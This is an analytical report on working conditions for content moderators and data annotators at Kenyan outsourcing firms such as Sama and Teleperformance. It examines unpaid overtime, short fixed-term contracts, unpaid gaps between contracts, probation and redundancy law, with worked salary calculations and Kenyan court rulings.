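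Speaking to the researchers, a moderator identified as S described arbitrary schedule changes and nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes, too short for a proper meal. M, a manager, also worked nine hours a day but had breaks totalling an hour. M's job included enforcing a quota of 50 tasks a day on the team.

Breaks could depend on the supervisor's permission, even in an emergency. In January 2022 an Ethiopian moderator at Sama, whom Coda Story calls Wabe, was reviewing a livestream of killings in his home country when he recognised some of the victims as friends. He asked his supervisor for five minutes and she refused. He left anyway and cried outside for 20 minutes. The general wage order has no rule on breaks during a shift, so a worker in Wabe's position would have to rely on the contract, company policy or another law.

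Workers in the contract study said that when staff shortages left too much work in the queue, they had to stay until they had finished every task. Sometimes they stayed until late at night, after public transport had stopped, and getting home was difficult and unsafe. The study does not link these accounts to a particular firm or record whether the workers received overtime pay. The accounts do show how, under an open-ended hours clause, a shift can end when the queue is empty rather than at a set time, so that how late people stay depends on the client's volume of work and the firm's staffing.

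### Unpaid time at Sama and the 2025 changes

In interviews, Sama workers told Fairwork that they could have compulsory activities beyond the hours Sama recognised as paid. These included finishing their targets, correcting tasks that had been sent back (rework), and attending meetings and wellness sessions.

A worker whom Fairwork calls Michael said that missing targets could lead to a formal warning, and that repeated underperformance could mean a meeting with human resources. Others said they felt pushed into unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. Workers also had reason to agree because they feared losing their next contract.

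When Sama removed the no-extra-pay wording from its templates, it said it already paid for overtime. Its claim and the workers' accounts may both be partly true, because Sama could have paid for overtime that managers approved and recorded but not for meetings or rework that nobody classed as overtime. Comparing payslips with attendance records from the same weeks would help to test this, but Fairwork does not report doing so.

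Sama made several other changes during the assessment:

- The overtime policy now states standard working hours and counts compulsory meetings, wellness sessions and delays beyond the worker's control as paid working time. Sama told workers and managers about the change.
- Workers have the option of time off in lieu, meaning paid time off instead of overtime pay. Sama had promised this in 2023.
- An automated system sets daily targets from average team performance, with the aim of matching them to standard working hours.
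- New mothers do not have to work night shifts for at least five months after they return from maternity leave.

It is unclear whether Sama's new policy counts rework as working time. In explaining the pay score, Fairwork lists rework among the activities that workers said could go unpaid, and says that Sama updated its policy to count "these activities" as working time. Its separate summary of the policy names meetings, wellness sessions and delays, but not rework. An annotator who has to redo a batch after a shift would need to see the policy itself to know whether that time counts.

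Time off in lieu could also be worth less than overtime pay. The wage order sets overtime pay at one and a half times the normal rate, so if Sama gives one hour off for each extra hour worked, the employee loses a third of the value. Fairwork does not say how much time off Sama gives for each hour of overtime, or whether a manager can insist on time off instead of payment.

The new target system may help if it removes the need to stay late. But if the team averages include work done in unpaid hours, that work could raise the next day's target. Fairwork does not describe how the system treats such work.

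Fairwork gave Sama the point for paying at least the minimum wage for all hours worked, based partly on a revised written overtime policy that it accepted as sufficient evidence. The report does not present later interviews or pay records showing that workers are now paid for meetings or rework. In 2023, Sama had also introduced measures to end unpaid overtime and Fairwork had awarded it both points for pay, but workers still described unpaid overtime in the next assessment.

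Removing a clause from a contract template does not change contracts that workers have already signed. Most Sama workers have fixed-term contracts, so they would normally get the new wording in their next one. Fairwork does not report whether Sama amended existing contracts sooner. Fairwork's list of changes includes no general right for workers to choose their shifts, and the protection from night work covers only mothers returning from leave.

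### The cost of one unpaid hour a day

Take a worker on the lowest monthly salary that Sama set for Kenya in August 2025, KSh 30,805, who does one unpaid hour a day, five days a week. That is 260 hours over a full year, or about 21.7 hours a month, before allowing for leave and public holidays. For employees who are not paid by the hour, the wage order sets the hourly rate at no less than 1/225 of the basic minimum monthly wage. Applying the same fraction to the worker's salary gives this result:

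- 30,805 ÷ 225 = KSh 136.91 for a normal hour
- 136.91 × 1.5 = KSh 205.37 for an hour of overtime
- 205.37 × 21.67 = about KSh 4,450 a month

The unpaid work is worth about 14% of the monthly salary, or roughly US$34 at the exchange rate Fairwork used. Over a year it comes to about KSh 53,400.

The result changes with the hourly rate. The 1/225 fraction is a legal minimum that assumes a 52-hour week, or about 225 hours a month. A 45-hour week comes to 195 hours a month, so dividing the same salary by 195 gives a higher rate. A firm might instead start from the legal minimum wage, which would lower the rate. The last row of the table uses the 2026 Nairobi minimum for a general clerk, KSh 27,796.51.

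| Basis for the hourly rate | One hour of overtime | 21.7 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's salary floor ÷ 225 | KSh 205 | KSh 4,450 |
| Sama's salary floor ÷ 195 | KSh 237 | KSh 5,134 |
| General clerk's minimum wage ÷ 225 | KSh 185 | KSh 4,015 |

All three figures assume that overtime starts after the contracted 45 hours. If it starts only after 52, the order requires no overtime pay for the five extra hours, which bring the week to 50. The worker would then have to rely on Sama's own policy, in which the company has promised since 2025 to pay for compulsory time. A Teleperformance worker with a 48-hour contract who also worked an extra hour a day would reach 53 hours a week, and at least one of those hours would count as overtime whether overtime starts after 48 hours or 52.

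Whatever the overtime rate, unpaid extra hours reduce what a worker earns per hour worked. At Sama's minimum salary, a 45-hour week pays about KSh 158 an hour, and five additional unpaid hours reduce that to about KSh 142. In its statement on the death of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Teleperformance moderator, Fairwork wrote that data workers in general "barely make above the minimum wage" once unpaid overtime and rework are taken into account.

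## Contract length and renewal

Sama workers told Fairwork that they accepted unpaid overtime partly because they feared losing their next contract. When a fixed-term contract ends, the employer can let the worker go by not renewing it, without having to dismiss them.

### Reading the clauses

Tighanimine and colleagues found that one Teleperformance employee in Nairobi had a three-month contract, while another had a one-year appointment letter under which the job "may or may not be renewed based on business needs/performance".

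Under the clause, a moderator can lose the job because of poor scores or because the client sends less work. Even a moderator with good scores and continuing work has no promise of another contract. The study quotes no deadline for Teleperformance to announce its decision on renewal and no requirement to explain it.

Sama issued extensions separately from the original contract, so working out the length of a job there takes several documents. One moderator started on a one-year contract, which Sama renewed twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months. A worker who recovered only the first contract would have no record in it of the later renewals, including the two short ones at the end.

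Tighanimine and colleagues interpret the one-week renewal as a way to show workers that they were disposable, but give no date or reason for it. Sama may only have needed a stopgap while managers prepared the next contract. Either way, the moderator spent that week not knowing whether there would be work the following Monday.

Sama may have issued the three-month extension because its work for Meta was ending. *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) collects accounts from women who, like Ranta, moderated Facebook for Sama. One of them, whom Ranta calls Jessica, had come to expect a 12-month renewal each year. In November 2022 Sama offered her three months, and managers told her not to worry. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was making all its moderators redundant.

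Moderators who sued Sama and Meta that year also said that Sama had people whose contracts ended after September 2022 sign month-to-month contracts, in retaliation for an earlier lawsuit by Daniel Motaung, a former moderator. Sama denied retaliating. These claims come from one side of a dispute, but a renewal much shorter than the previous contract is a good reason to ask the employer about the client's plans.

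### Lengths and renewals in the union survey

Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about their contract length, 22 (35%) had contracts of six to twelve months, 15 (24%) had contracts of less than three months, and 14 (22%) had contracts of more than a year. Five had contracts of three to six months, and seven reported having no contract.

Of the 55 people who answered a question about renewal, 20 (36%) had renewed their contracts three or more times, four had renewed twice and 14 once. Thirteen had never renewed, and four did not know.

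Almost everyone who reported the shortest contracts and the most frequent renewals had worked for Sama. But 48 (71%) of the 68 people who named an employer had worked there, and Sama workers would therefore make up a large share of almost any answer. The last column of the table shows how many Sama workers would be expected to give each answer if they had answered like everyone else.

| Answer | Everyone | Sama workers | Expected at 71% |
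|---|---|---|---|
| Contract under three months | 15 | 14 | About 11 |
| Renewed three or more times | 20 | 18 | About 14 |
| Never renewed | 13 | 10 | About 9 |

Short contracts and repeated renewals seem to have been more common at Sama than at the other firms, although a difference of three or four people is weak evidence. Sama workers were no more likely than others to report never having had a renewal.

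The number of renewals is a poor measure of job security without the length of each contract. Three renewals cover four months of work if each contract lasts a month, and four years if each lasts a year. The survey also asked for a single contract length, so the Sama moderator whose terms ran for a year, a week and three months would have had no obvious answer.

Pidoux and colleagues conclude that companies rely on short and medium-term contracts instead of permanent employment. Their published categories don't list permanent jobs separately, so a few of the 14 people in the longest category could have had one. Fairwork's evidence rules out permanent jobs for these workers at Sama, at least in 2025.

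### The bench

Workers at Sama call the time between the end of one contract and a possible new one "the bench". Fairwork found that Sama provided no wages or benefits during this time. One worker called it "a sort of workplace purgatory". Michael, who had worked at Sama since 2021, remembered his spells on the bench as particularly stressful.

Sama pays no severance when it lets a fixed-term contract expire. Kenyan law ties severance to redundancy, so the firm may owe it if it cuts the same job a month before the contract ends. Workers can bring a colleague to the meeting with human resources when a contract ends, but not a union official or a lawyer.

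Fairwork does not report how long people usually spend on the bench. A worker on Sama's lowest Kenyan salary of KSh 30,805 who spent one month on the bench after every six months of work would earn an average of about KSh 26,400 a month, less than the 2026 Nairobi minimum wage of KSh 27,796.51 for a general clerk. Sama would not be breaking the minimum wage rules, because they apply only to months in which the person is employed.

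Time on the bench can also interrupt benefits that depend on length of service. In 2025 Sama changed its leave policy so that returning workers in Kenya can take paid sick leave immediately if they previously worked at least two consecutive months. Workers who fall ill while on the bench still get no sick pay.

*Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023), the first of the two Fairwork assessments, reported workers' accounts of Sama making pregnant colleagues redundant or putting them on the bench shortly before they were due to give birth. These women missed the three months of paid maternity leave that Sama gave its employees. The assessment does not give the number of cases. Sama responded by setting up a channel for workers to report a pregnancy without telling their line manager, and added maternity leave to its whistleblowing policy.

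### Renewal by performance score

David, a worker who spoke to Fairwork for the 2025 assessment, had been at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts, which the company renewed according to his performance scores. Faith, an image annotator who joined in 2023, got a new contract every six months with no guarantee of the next.

Cant and colleagues had already described this on the production floor, where workers who were behind on their targets knew they had to catch up before their contract ended or be high on the list for non-renewal. A manager who wanted to get rid of someone could wait for the end date instead of proving poor performance or going through a disciplinary hearing, as an employer would normally have to do before a dismissal.

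The pressure to catch up, and the fear of the bench that workers described to Fairwork, help explain the unpaid overtime. Workers who believe they could lose their next contract by missing a target may stay late without being ordered to. This makes the overtime hard to prove, since there may be no order to point to.

Job insecurity also discourages complaints. David said that he and his colleagues had tried to speak up but feared for their jobs. Faith said that when workers raised problems, managers reminded them how many other people wanted the job. One of the former moderators in the contract study said that raising concerns had no effect and risked termination. Managers often asked the moderators in that study to train new colleagues, which the moderators took as a sign that the firm could easily replace them.

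In response to the 2025 findings, Sama promised safeguards to keep a worker's grievance history out of renewal decisions, and promised to share combined grievance figures with its staff every year. Fairwork gave no point for either promise because Sama was still putting them into practice. Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether the safeguards work, because a team leader who resents a complaint can give the worker a lower performance score, and the renewal decision will then appear to rest on performance alone.

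Workers could challenge a decision more easily if they could see the scores behind it. The former moderators in the contract study never received their scores or any explanation of how the firms calculated them. At Sama, some workers said in 2025 that they could not take leave when they wanted or that managers made them take it at particular times. The company then changed its policy to let staff choose their dates within reason. Fairwork does not link these complaints to renewal or describe how Sama treats absences when it scores performance, which an annotator would need to know before taking leave near the end of a contract.

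### Short projects as the reason for short contracts

Clients can stop buying an outsourcing firm's services, and Sama relied on this in the lawsuit over its 2023 redundancies. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) includes the judge's summary of Sama's affidavits. Meta was Sama's only moderation client, and Sama argued that once that business ended, it had no tasks for the moderators and no income to pay them. It estimated that keeping them until the end of April would cost about KSh 22.9 million, and said the financial strain would affect 3,000 other staff. It also said that annotation required different qualifications and already had enough workers.

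That case was about redundancy, but the reasoning extends to contract length. A firm with one client for a service cannot honestly promise permanent work in it. Moderators are often hired for a particular language, so an Amharic speaker may have no other role at the firm when the client's Amharic work ends. Sama's loss of Meta's annotation work in 2026 illustrates the risk, as it led the firm to announce 1,108 job cuts. A contract that runs as long as the project at least gives the worker a date to plan around.

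The argument justifies contracts that last as long as the client's project, but several of Sama's were much shorter. Sama began moderating content in March 2019, according to its redundancy notice, and stopped in March 2023. Cant and colleagues found in 2023 that a significant proportion of Sama's annotation workers were on contracts of one or three months, and that some had been working on such contracts for years. Annotation projects could also last for years. One worker in Uganda, whom they call Abbo, had been on the same project since 2019.

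Sama's explanation in 2023 also weakens the project argument. Its top managers told the Fairwork team that they had not known how widespread one-month contracts were, and that the practice had spread without their input. If so, they had not matched those contracts to the clients' plans. Local managers may have preferred them for another reason, such as the ease of dropping people who missed targets.

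A firm that may lose a client can still employ people on longer contracts and make them redundant, with notice and severance, if the work ends. Sama did this with its moderators in 2023. Short contracts shift the cost of losing a client from the firm to its workers, which may let the firm charge clients less. Whether Sama could have afforded longer contracts depends on what its clients paid, which is not public.

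### Sama's one-year commitment

After the 2023 findings, Sama promised to lengthen its basic contracts. Fairwork later summarised the promise as making one-year contracts the default, or matching them to client projects where possible. The original terms, as Cant and colleagues set them out, were more complicated:

- The promise covered workers on long-term projects that lasted beyond the probation period.
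- These workers would have the option of a contract for at least a year.
- If the client had no right to end the project early or reduce its volume, the contract could instead run to the end of the client's own contract.
- Sama could offer less if it had good reason to believe that the project would not run its full course at the expected volume. Senior executives, including the head of sales, had to approve this.

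The last condition gave Sama considerable discretion, because a firm whose clients can leave at short notice always has reason to doubt that a project will last. The executives who made that judgment also had an interest in keeping costs flexible. Sama said that management would review the policy every quarter.

By 2025 Sama had done part of this. It gave Fairwork evidence that its fixed-term contracts now lasted at least as long as its workers' projects. Fairwork called this a significant improvement on 2023, and it was part of the reason Sama received the first point for contracts. But Sama had not made one-year contracts the default.

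A one-year minimum contract protects workers better than a contract matched to the project when the project lasts less than a year. If a client leaves after seven months, a worker with a one-year contract still has five months left, so Sama must find them other work or go through a redundancy. A worker whose contract covered only the seven-month project leaves on the end date with no severance. Sama kept its promise to match contracts to projects but not the one-year minimum, which costs it more when projects are short.

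Faith's six-monthly renewals could fit the new practice of matching contracts to project length if her projects lasted six months, but Fairwork does not give their length. The evidence for the new practice came from Sama itself. A worker could check whether a contract follows it by asking how long the client's project will run and comparing that with the contract's end date.

As of October 2025, Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people with several years of service. Fairwork's standard for secure employment includes the option of a permanent contract after three years, a point David had already passed. The project argument is weakest for long-serving workers like him, because a company with over 3,000 workers in Kenya and many clients can expect to need at least some of its experienced annotators whichever client leaves. However, the size of the 2026 cuts shows that Sama could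 not have promised permanent contracts to everyone.

### Renewal in the Kenyan courts

Workers whose employer does not renew their contract sometimes claim a "legitimate expectation" of renewal. The idea comes from administrative law, where it may be unfair for someone in authority to withdraw a benefit they have led a person reasonably to expect. In employment cases, the worker argues that the firm's words or conduct amounted to a promise of another contract.

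The Court of Appeal took a strict view in February 2023 in Kenya Law's *Transparency International* (2023). Transparency International's Kenyan office had employed a deputy director for two years under a contract that made any extension "subject to satisfactory performance" and to the organisation's continuing need for her services. Two months before the end date, the office told her that it would not renew the contract and gave no reasons. The trial judge found that she had met the conditions, treated the clause as a promise and awarded her KSh 3.9 million.

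The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the employer decides whether to use a renewal clause, that letting a fixed-term contract expire is not unfair termination, and that the employer need not give reasons unless the contract requires them. The employee's renewal clause was more generous than Teleperformance's, which expressly allows the firm not to renew. A Teleperformance moderator who relied on that wording alone would very probably lose.

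The court quoted with approval an earlier appeal in which an employee received two months' pay because the employer had not given the notice the contract required. A firm that misses a contract's deadline for announcing non-renewal may therefore owe money, even though it was free to let the contract end.

It is less clear whether anything beyond the contract can create an expectation of renewal. The judges wrote that the doctrine "does not arise" in the renewal of a fixed-term contract, but they also set out the Supreme Court's general test. It requires a public authority to have made a clear and unambiguous promise that it had the power to make and that was reasonable to rely on. Sama and Teleperformance are private companies, so a moderator would have difficulty meeting the public authority requirement.

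Employment judges have sometimes been more willing to consider such claims against private employers. They have looked for consistent renewals, signs that the employer treated the person as permanent staff, and reasonable reliance by the worker. Jessica's yearly renewals would help her on the first point. Her managers' advice not to worry is much vaguer than a promise of another year. Sama's written commitment in 2023 was more specific, but its exceptions would make it hard to call unambiguous.

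In July 2026, the Employment and Labour Relations Court dismissed a petition for 15 clinical officers whose contracts at a Nairobi hospital had not been renewed (Wamaitha, 2026, *KU clinical officers lose bid to have contracts renewed*). The judge held that workers on fixed-term contracts are not automatically entitled to renewal.

Later that month the Court of Appeal ruled for workers who had made a different argument. They had worked for Embu County on successive contracts of six months to a year, some for as long as 20 years. The law firm Oraro's *Continuous Fixed-Term Contracts vis-a-vis Permanent Employment* (2026) explains that the court looked at the actual relationship instead of the label on the contract. It found that the work was permanent and continuous, and that the county had used the series of contracts to deny workers their legal protections. The court was deciding whether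 the contracts were genuine, so its ruling did not overturn the Transparency International judgment on whether an employer must renew a genuine fixed-term contract.

Mwanaspoti's *Employers can't keep workers on temporary contracts for long, court rules* reports that the court ordered the county to move about 256 health workers to permanent and pensionable terms. It also reports that the court rejected a claim of pay discrimination for lack of evidence. Oraro reports that the court found the use of successive contracts discriminatory. Both accounts may be right, since the claims are different.

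The Embu argument seems more promising for long-serving moderators and annotators than a claim of legitimate expectation, and it may suit Sama's annotators best. Oraro advises that courts will ask whether the employer continuously needs the work as an integral part of its operations. In the 2023 lawsuit, Sama said that annotation was its core business and moderation was not. An annotator with several years of renewals could cite that statement against the company. Former Sama moderators would find the argument harder to make, because Sama has stopped doing moderation work.

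Sama could distinguish its annotators from Embu's health workers, who served a public employer with a permanent need for them, some of them for five times as long as David. It can point to real projects with real end dates, and it could argue that each spell on the bench broke the continuity of the job. An annotator would reply that they were waiting on the bench for the same employer to call them back, and that Sama's sick-leave policy counts service from before the gap. No court has yet decided these points for an outsourcing firm's annotators. A worker raising them would need every contract and extension letter, the dates of each unpaid gap, and some record that the same tasks continued from one contract to the next.

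## Probation, notice and redundancy

An outsourcing firm can let a contract expire, dismiss a worker during or after probation, or make the worker redundant, which means dismissing them because the job has ended through no fault of their own. Sections 35 to 45 of the Employment Act, as published by Kenya Law, set different minimum duties for each case. The table lists these duties for an employee with a monthly salary.

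| How the job ends | Notice | What the firm must show | Payment beyond wages and unused leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal in probation | 7 days, or pay instead | Nothing, on the wording of the Act, but judges have ruled otherwise | None |
| Dismissal after probation | 28 days, or pay instead | A valid and fair reason, and a fair procedure | None if fair, up to 12 months' pay if unfair |
| Expiry | None, unless the contract requires it | Nothing, unless the contract requires reasons | None |
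| Redundancy | One month, or a month's pay instead | A real redundancy and a fair choice of whom to dismiss | At least 15 days' pay for each completed year |

A contract can give the worker more than these amounts. In all four cases, the firm must also give a certificate of service to anyone who worked there for at least four consecutive weeks. The certificate records the start and end dates, which a worker needs to calculate severance.

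### Probation at Teleperformance

The Teleperformance employee with a one-year appointment letter had six months' probation, and the employee with the three-month contract had one month. Tighanimine and colleagues report that the firm could end the job with 15 days' notice during probation. They describe no probation terms for the two Sama moderators, although Sama's 2023 promise of longer contracts referred to a probation period.

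Teleperformance's six-month probation and 15-day notice period both comply with the Act, though Tighanimine and colleagues criticise the probation as extensive and the notice as short. Section 42 allows six months of probation, plus up to six more if the employee agrees, and requires only seven days' notice.

Section 42 also limits the total time an employer can keep someone on probation, so a firm that restarted probation with each renewal of a short contract would eventually exceed the limit. None of the recovered terms in the study shows a firm doing this. According to CM Advocates' *Understanding Probationary contracts in Kenya* (2025), a probationary contract must also be in writing and expressly state that it is probationary, so a firm that cannot produce such a document would find it hard to rely on probation.

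Probation weakens a worker's position mainly by removing protection against dismissal. Under section 42(1), the employer does not have to hold the hearing that section 41 requires before dismissing someone for misconduct or poor performance. Section 47(6) prevents probationers from taking a complaint of unfair termination to a labour officer, the government official who handles such disputes. On this wording, Teleperformance could have dismissed a moderator in the fifth month for low scores without discussing the scores with them.

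Kenyan judges have disagreed about whether section 42(1) of the Employment Act is constitutional. In one earlier case, a judge held that the contract strictly governs dismissal during probation, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Termination of employees on probation*. In 2016 the Employment and Labour Relations Court held that the section violates Article 41 of the Constitution, which protects labour rights. The court's Nairobi bench declared it unconstitutional again in 2021, according to Shaw's *Terminating Probationary Contracts Without A Hearing Declared Unconstitutional By Kenyan Courts* (2021). A September 2023 judgment, published on Kenya Law, criticised the section for denying probationers the protection that confirmed employees have, and noted that the Act is older than the 2010 Constitution.

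A moderator dismissed during probation today therefore has a good argument that they were entitled to a hearing and a reason. But section 42(1) still appears in the published Act, so a manager who reads only the statute may not know about the rulings. The Court of Appeal could also disagree with them.

Section 45(3) of the published Act also limits the right to complain of unfair termination to employees with at least 13 months of continuous service, which nobody on a single one-year contract could reach. The High Court struck this rule down in 2012, in a case brought by Samuel Momanyi, who had worked for three days short of a year, according to the article *Termination of Probationary Contracts in Kenya*. Without that ruling, an outsourcing firm could have avoided most unfair termination claims by keeping its contracts to a year.

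### Dismissal after probation

Tighanimine and colleagues do not report the notice period that applied after probation at either firm. If a contract does not specify one, an employee paid monthly is due 28 days' notice, as CMS's *Dismissals and Termination of Employment in Kenya* confirms. A longer period in the contract takes priority. The employer can instead end the job at once and pay wages for the notice period.

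Even when it gives notice, an employer must prove under sections 43 and 45 that it followed a fair procedure and had a valid reason for the dismissal, connected with the employee's conduct, capacity or compatibility or with the firm's operational requirements. The employment court applied this burden of proof in a January 2026 judgment (Kenya Law, 2026). If the complaint is about poor performance, the manager must explain it to the worker, who can bring a colleague or a shop-floor union representative. Moderators who never saw their scores could use these rules to ask for the evidence against them.

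An employer can dismiss a worker without notice for gross misconduct. The Act's examples include refusing a "lawful and proper command" and being absent from the workplace without permission or other lawful cause. The rule on commands could affect workers who refuse extra hours under an open-ended hours clause. An order to work beyond the weekly limits in the wage order would not be lawful, so refusing it should not count as misconduct, but refusing an extra hour within those limits is riskier. The rule on absence could affect a moderator who leaves the desk in distress, as Wabe did at Sama, though the moderator could argue that distress is an "other lawful cause".

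Some reasons for dismissal are always unfair under section 46, including pregnancy, taking leave, union activity and making a well-founded complaint against the employer. Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he led an attempt to unionise the Facebook moderators. According to TIME's reporting, summarised in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that Motaung's actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Bullying can justify a dismissal, so the case depends on whether the evidence supports that reason or his union activity.

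### Expiry and redundancy compared

The Employment Act has no rules on how long fixed-term contracts can last or how often an employer can renew them, according to WageIndicator's *Contracts and Dismissals*. This makes the difference between expiry and redundancy valuable to an employer. Take a worker on KSh 40,000 a month, the base salary of the two Sama moderators in the contract study, who has completed two years. That is a realistic length of service, since research that Vota cites put average tenure at Sama's delivery centre at 25 months in 2020. The calculation assumes that:

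- the worker had two one-year contracts with no gap between them;
- the firm has paid all wages up to the last day, and no leave is outstanding;
- the contract offers nothing beyond the legal minimum;
- the worker belongs to the National Social Security Fund, the state pension scheme, and so does not qualify for the separate "service pay" in section 35;
- one day's pay is a thirtieth of the monthly salary.

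Severance is then 40,000 ÷ 30 × 15 days × 2 years, or KSh 40,000.

| Payment due at the end | Expiry | Redundancy after a month's notice | Redundancy with pay instead of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance | 0 | KSh 40,000 | KSh 40,000 |
| Pay instead of notice | 0 | 0 | KSh 40,000 |
| Total | 0 | KSh 40,000 | KSh 80,000 |

A worker who serves out the notice also earns KSh 40,000 in wages for that month. Either way, a worker made redundant receives two months' salary more than one whose contract expires. For 200 such workers the difference is KSh 16 million, so a firm that expects to lose a client has a reason to shorten its contracts beforehand. The former Sama moderators who complained of month-to-month contracts after September 2022 stood to lose this money as well as their job security.

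The result depends on how pay and service are counted. Section 40 does not define a day's pay, and dividing the salary by 26 working days instead of 30 would raise severance to about KSh 46,150. Including the KSh 20,000 monthly allowance that the two moderators received would raise the largest total to KSh 120,000. A worker who leaves a week before the second anniversary has completed only one year, which reduces severance to KSh 20,000.

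Gaps between contracts could reduce severance more. Someone who worked four six-month contracts with gaps between them has also worked for two years in total. If a court accepted that the gaps broke the continuity of the job, this worker would have no completed year and no severance, although section 40 refers to "each completed year of service" without requiring one unbroken contract.

If the worker proves that the redundancy was unfair, the court can award up to 12 months' gross pay, or KSh 480,000 on the base salary. The factors it considers include length of service and how long the worker could reasonably have expected the job to continue, so a contract with two months left would probably support a smaller award than one with ten.

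### The end of Facebook moderation at Sama, 2023

Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop moderating content in March. Vota puts the loss at about 200 jobs, roughly 3% of the company's staff. Sama paid severance of undisclosed size and offered 12 months of mental health support after the jobs ended, according to a report in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's collection. A moderator who started when the work began in March 2019 had at most four completed years there, so the legal minimum severance on a base salary of KSh 40,000 was KSh 80,000.

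The time between January and the end of March was longer than the month that section 40 requires. But the employer must also notify the labour officer and give written notice to the union or, if the employee does not belong to one, to the employee personally, so a public announcement alone is not enough. Moderators formed their own union only in May 2023, so most of them were probably due personal letters.

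The moderators alleged in their lawsuit that Sama had issued no redundancy notices, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Sama files that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered contain redundancy letters for both former moderators. If these letters date from the closure, at least some people did receive a notice. The study does not give the letters' dates or wording, and the letters cannot show whether Sama notified the labour officer.

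The main dispute was whether the redundancy was genuine. Meta still needed people to moderate posts from the region, and Majorel took over the work in the same city. The moderators argued that their jobs had therefore not disappeared, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. They saw the closure as retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. Sama replied that it had lost its only moderation client, and Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators.

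Whether the moderators were redundant depends largely on whether a court considers only Sama's need for their work or also the fact that the same work continued under another contractor. On the first view, their jobs ended when Sama left moderation, even if leaving was its own choice. The wording of section 40 favours Sama, because it places duties on the employer and does not oblige a new contractor to take over the old one's staff. An instruction not to hire the moderators would be harder to defend, since losing a contract is no reason to keep experienced staff out of the next one.

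More recent rulings may help the moderators make Sama justify its decision. In June 2026 the employment court held that an employer must prove that a job truly became unnecessary, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) describes the decision as a higher legal bar for employers. But Sama could meet that test more easily than a firm that only reorganised its departments, because it closed the whole business line.

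The employment court suspended the terminations on 21 March 2023 while the lawsuit continued. Sama then left some moderators off its April payroll, and on 11 May the court ordered it to pay them (Njanja, 2023, *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator*). When Sama announced a much larger round of redundancies in April 2026, the courts were still considering whether the earlier ones were lawful.

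### The 1,108 notices of April 2026

The accounts of the 2026 job cuts agree on the number of workers but not on when their jobs were to end.

| Account | Date of notice | End of the jobs | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamau | Wednesday 15 April | End of April | 15 days |
| TechCabal | Thursday 16 April | Later in April | 14 days at most |
| WeeTracker | Thursday 16 April | Six days later | 6 days |

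Kamau's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) gives the earliest date, and WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) gives the shortest notice. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* gives no exact end date. Some of the difference may come from confusing the end of the Meta project, which Tech-ish also placed later in April, with the end of the workers' employment.

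A month's notice from 16 April would have run to the middle of May, so the notice by itself was too short in every account. Sama could have complied with the one-month rule by paying each person a month's wages instead. If all 1,108 people were on its lowest Kenyan salary of KSh 30,805, that would have cost about KSh 34 million, before severance. Sama said it was following section 40 and would offer counselling and help with the transition, but the press reports do not say whether it paid wages instead of notice.

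Payment may not have been enough for union members. Section 40 requires the employer to tell the union and the labour officer at least a month before the termination date, and does not allow payment instead of this notice. If any of the 1,108 workers belonged to a union, an April end date would have been lawful only if Sama had told their union by March.

TechCabal reported that most of the workers selected for redundancy worked on the cancelled Meta project, which implies that some did not. Section 40 requires an employer to consider seniority, skill, ability and reliability when choosing whom to dismiss. The loss of the project explains why its annotators had no work, but Sama would need another explanation for selecting anyone from elsewhere.

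Meta told the BBC that it had ended the contract because Sama "don't meet our standards", according to WeeTracker. Sama defended its work and said that Meta had never notified it of any failure. According to SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*, Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of a workers' organisation called the Africa Tech Workers Movement, told the BBC that the reason was that Meta did not want workers speaking out about people reviewing footage from its smart glasses. Meta has not directly addressed the allegation.

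The timing fits Wambalo's account, because Meta ended the contract less than two months after the Swedish investigation. But Meta could also have ended it because the leak was embarrassing and raised doubts about Sama's ability to protect users' privacy, which Meta might describe as a failure of standards. Wambalo had spoken with workers on the project but is also suing Meta over the 2023 dismissals, and no published internal Meta document shows which explanation is correct.

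Even proof that Meta retaliated might not make the redundancies unfair under the Employment Act. The test in section 43 is what reason the employer genuinely believed it had. The employer was Sama, which had lost the work whatever Meta's motive. Section 46 protects people who bring complaints or legal proceedings against their employer, but does not mention speaking to journalists about a client. Workers would have a stronger case against Sama over short notice, unpaid severance or unfair selection.

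Any such claim became harder to collect in November 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors that TIME had reviewed. Section 40 does not apply to dismissals caused by insolvency, and a separate part of the Act governs those workers' claims. But the April notices came almost seven months earlier, and Sama attributed them to the lost contract, so the redundancy rules should still determine what it owed those workers. Workers whom Sama has not fully paid now have to claim against a company in liquidation, and should first check whether the Kenyan entity named on their contract is the one winding down.

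## Stated pay, bonuses and allowances

Overtime, notice pay and severance depend on salary, so a worker claiming any of them needs a document that states it. Tighanimine and colleagues found the salaries of all four former moderators whose terms they recovered, but one contract did not state the salary. Both firms also offered a bonus of up to a fifth of salary for meeting targets, but did not list the targets.

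### Where the salary appeared

| Worker | Monthly pay | Document that gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| W4, Sama | KSh 40,000 plus a KSh 20,000 allowance | Offer letter only |
| W5, Sama | The same salary | Contract |
| W1, Teleperformance | KSh 30,000, "inclusive of house allowance" | Appointment letter |
| W3, Teleperformance | KSh 36,000, "inclusive of house allowance" | Contract or offer letter |

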